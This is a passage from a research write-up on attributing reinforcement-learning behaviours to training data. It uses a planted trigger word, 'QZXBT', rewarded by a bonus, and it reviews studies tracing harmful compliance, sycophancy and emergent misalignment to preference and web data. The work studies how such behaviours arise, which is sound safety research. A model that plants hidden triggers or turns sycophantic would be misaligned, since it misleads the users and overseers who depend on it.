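GRPO's normalization explains why gradient size works so well. GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, so any group whose rewards differ gets advantages of a similar size. A group with equal rewards contributes nothing, since Nautiyal used no KL penalty. Suppose all four responses in a group contain QZXBT and would otherwise earn equal rewards. Each is eligible for the bonus with probability 1/2, so the chance that all or none are eligible is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, and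 the bonus creates an update in seven out of eight such groups. If two of the responses get the bonus, the rewards are 8, 8, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages. Once the bonus ends, the same group produces no gradient. A step's gradient therefore tends to be larger while the bonus is active, because more of its groups have unequal rewards.

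Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, described a related problem that occurs with fixed datasets. Gradient methods rank samples with large losses too high and samples that the model already predicts confidently too low. When Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, the usual methods failed to rank the zeros as influential on predictions for other zeros. Their method, GAS, divides each gradient by its length, and corrections of this kind improved the ranking by up to 25 times on their measure.

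The cosine similarity in the table is essentially GAS, but its precision matched that of the plain inner product to three decimals. A likely reason is that a step with no gradient has no direction to compare, so dividing by length can't remove the gap between steps that trained the policy and steps that didn't.

The test also had little room to detect differences between responses within a step. If 9 of the 16 responses in a step received the bonus, a method that gives all 16 the same score can't do better than 9/16, or 0.56, on that step. When Nautiyal compared only the early steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, and even a perfect method could have scored only about 0.11 above chance. So the result doesn't show that gradients lack information about individual responses.

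The local buffer scores zero for a different reason. This baseline searches only responses from late in training, long after the bonus had ended, so it can't find any of the right ones. Hu and colleagues' framework explains each round's update using that round's own records, and they never claimed that a late buffer contains the origin of an early behaviour. A fair test would score each of the 16 responses in an early step and check which of them raised the probability of QZXBT in that step.

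### Fluency and unstable results for individual responses

Nautiyal computed separate gradients for individual responses. The training logs stored only hashes of the original responses' text, so the model saved at step 100 generated new groups of responses to use instead. The test was whether a method ranks a response that contains QZXBT above one from the same group that doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

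By step 100, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT. Responses without it were unusual, so the model tended to give them a lower probability. Fluency, the average log-probability of a response's tokens, therefore predicted the label without any gradients. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS. On all three seeds, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same responses.

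To control for this, Nautiyal removed the linear effect of fluency within each group. The target was the gradient of a sentence containing QZXBT minus the gradient of the same sentence with QZXBT replaced by a neutral word, so that fluency would cancel there too. The table gives the AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Seed | GAS | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
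| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

GAS and gradient size each beat chance on two seeds, but seed 2 is the only one where both do. Nautiyal had decided in advance to count GAS as a success only if it clearly beat both chance and gradient size. No seed met this standard, although seed 1 missed it only because its confidence interval was 0.152 wide, above the limit of 0.15.

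The result for seed 1 changed when the same model wrote a new set of responses. The AUC for GAS fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and the new interval included 0.5. Sampling noise could explain this drop, because the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.055 if the second interval is about as wide as the first. The AUCs from all five sets of responses average 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.04 if we treat them as independent, so GAS may be slightly better than chance or no better at all.

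The difference between training runs looks more real for gradient size. Two sets of responses gave 0.726 and 0.667 on seed 0, but 0.524 and 0.581 on seed 1. The habit itself also varied under identical settings, with QZXBT appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of the answers to the 20 test prompts on the three seeds by the end of training. A single run can't show whether a method works when results vary this much.

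In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating how data change the distribution of outcomes across training runs. This could show, for example, that a group of rollouts makes a habit strong in some runs and weak in others without changing the average.

The label is a more basic limitation of this test. On seed 0, about 47% of the early responses received the bonus and only half were eligible, so about 94% must have contained QZXBT. Whether a response received the bonus was therefore mostly random, and its text doesn't show the outcome. A new response written at step 100 never received a bonus. The test measures whether gradients can distinguish responses with QZXBT from responses without it, which a word search does perfectly. It doesn't establish whether attribution can identify the original rollouts that strengthened the habit.

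### A signal in the trigger tokens

One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of only the QZXBT tokens in a response with two targets. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, all clearly above zero, when the target came from QZXBT where it occurred in the model's own responses. They were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 for a target made by placing QZXBT artificially at the start of a reply. The gradient for producing a word depends on the text before it, so a target built in the wrong context can be useless or even point in the wrong direction.

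Summing the gradients of all the tokens in a response can dilute this signal. Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose gradients are equally long and nearly perpendicular, and one of them has a similarity of 0.23 with the target while the rest have none. The sum is about ten times as long as any single gradient, so the similarity for the whole response is only about 0.023.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found the same kind of dilution in supervised fine-tuning. They taught a language model invented facts and tested whether attribution could find the documents that stated each one. In one experiment, an inner product of gradients found only 1% of those documents when it used every token, but 30% when it used only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens.

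They also changed the loss used to compute the gradients. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the usual gradient is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the token's log-odds. At $p = 0.99$, this factor shrinks the gradient by 99%, even if the token states the fact in question. Using log-odds removed the factor and raised the share of documents found to 35%. Combining log-odds with the top ten tokens raised it to 100%.

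Log-odds may be less suitable for explaining a reinforcement learning run. Training on a token the policy is already confident in produces a small update, and log-odds removes the factor that reflects this. A log-odds score could therefore find where a behaviour appears without measuring how much the training step strengthened it. However, Yu and colleagues found that log-odds also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate benchmark that retrains the model, so the benefit goes beyond finding matching text.

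Nautiyal's token-level result is promising, but it isn't yet an attribution method. The experiment compared QZXBT tokens with a target made from QZXBT tokens in similar contexts, so some agreement is unsurprising. It also used a single invented word, which may be unusually easy to trace. A useful next test would be to score the early rollouts by their trigger tokens and advantages, remove the highest-scoring ones and retrain.

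Many behaviours have no trigger word. For these, *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, offers another way to build a target. The model writes several responses to a prompt designed to bring out the behaviour, and a language model scores how strongly each response shows it. The target is the gradient of the GRPO loss on these responses, with the scores as rewards. This keeps the behaviour in its natural context, but the quality of the target is limited by the accuracy of the scores.

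### Evaluating an attribution method

An attribution method can also fail for reasons unrelated to online data collection. Besides the error from assuming SGD when training uses AdamW, Deng and colleagues found errors from the first-order approximation and from rounding and other hardware effects. The rounding and hardware errors were usually much smaller.

Deng and colleagues' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with true effects for a supervised Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.000006, even after they accounted for AdamW. At 0.0000005, the correlation was 0.67. Nautiyal trained a model of similar size at 0.000005, so an estimator that followed effects through that run might well be inaccurate even if the data were fixed. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each sample's error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the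 true error was 0.83 to 0.89 on small image networks, but they haven't tested it in reinforcement learning.

These findings and the problems in BehaviorTrace suggest the following procedure for evaluating an attribution method:

1. Define the behaviour, what to remove and whether to replay or recollect the later data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, studied a simple image classifier for which they could compute influence accurately. Measuring the effect on the loss or on the classifier's raw output produced different rankings, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.
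2. Confirm the cause by retraining without it, and compare this with removing the same amount of other data at random. Use the same settings as in the attribution test.
3. Check that the compressed gradients include the parameters that matter. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 entries, which covered about 43 tokens of the vocabulary and left out the trigger entirely.
4. Build the target from places where the behaviour really occurs.
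5. Calculate the chance score and the best possible score before deciding what counts as success.
6. Compare the method with rankings that need no target, such as gradient size, fluency, reward and training step. If the behaviour has an obvious marker, include a word search.
7. Repeat the test with several training runs and several sets of responses from each model.
8. Remove the highest-ranked samples and retrain, collecting new data if the question is about recollection. The behaviour should weaken more than it does after removing the samples chosen by the simpler rankings.

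The last two steps take the most compute. Vary and colleagues show how to reduce this when the test uses LDS. Their noise correction matched the accuracy of the usual five-run test with between a fifth and half as many training runs. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets, which made 32 subsets as informative as 96. Their tests used supervised learning, and new rollouts may add much more noise.

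### Behaviours with many small causes

BehaviorTrace tests attribution on a favourable case, because the cause is confined to the first 200 steps and has an obvious marker. Xiao and Aranguri studied a behaviour that nobody had planted. Their model complied with harmful requests that ended in a formatting instruction, and they traced this to the DPO data. They ranked the data using a probe, the direction in the model's activations that represents the change in behaviour. Adding this direction to the pre-DPO model's activations raised compliance from 0% to as much as 29% when the formatting instruction was present, and had little effect when it was absent. This is good evidence that the probe captured the right behaviour.

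The probe was also cheaper, ranking all the preference pairs for about $30 of computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model judge. Removing the top-ranked pairs, many of them visibly mislabelled, reduced the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri reduced it further by removing every pair whose preferred response came from any of four models, out of the 20 that had written the data. This lowered the rate of harmful responses from 7.63% to as little as 1.17%, depending on how they chose the four models.

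The same kind of probe failed on sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. But only 11 of about 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. Overall, about 6% of preferred responses endorsed the user's view, much the same as among rejected responses.

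When Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, sycophancy barely changed. Under the original training settings, training on the 25,000 pairs that another method selected as most sycophantic made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect when they came from the half of the data where one large model wrote every preferred response and one small model wrote every rejected one. Developers could therefore discard more than 70% of the whole dataset and still get the same sycophancy.

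Each of these results has another possible explanation. The selection methods may rank pairs badly, and a large random sample would include many members of a concentrated group of harmful pairs. The strongest evidence for a diffuse cause comes from changing the models that generated the responses. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The trained model's sycophancy rate was 35% when the large model's responses were preferred and 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairs of models, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The signal appears to lie in a consistent difference between the two models' responses that can't be seen in any single pair of responses.

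A score for one sample means little in such a case. Suppose sycophancy rises steadily over the first 75,000 pairs and levels off once it has risen by 20 percentage points. If the dataset has 260,000 interchangeable pairs, removing any one of them has no effect, even though the dataset as a whole causes the behaviour. Data Shapley would divide the credit equally and give each pair about 0.00008 percentage points. If the sycophancy rate varied by half a percentage point between seeds, confirming an effect of that size would take nearly 700 million training runs with the pair and as many without it. Even an exact ranking of the pairs would not be useful, because they are all equally responsible.

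Estimators also perform poorly when a cause is far less diffuse than this. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%.

For a diffuse behaviour, it is better to ask which shared property of the data produces it, such as the model that wrote the responses, the rule that labelled them or a recurring theme. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for themes behind the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. They found internal features that controlled the behaviour and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests which documents to test, but only retraining without them would show whether they cause the behaviour.

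In online reinforcement learning, the shared property is often the reward. If we removed one of the 1,500 boosted responses in BehaviorTrace and let training continue, the habit would probably be just as strong, because later responses containing QZXBT could still earn the bonus. Removing the bonus would change the reward for every later response.
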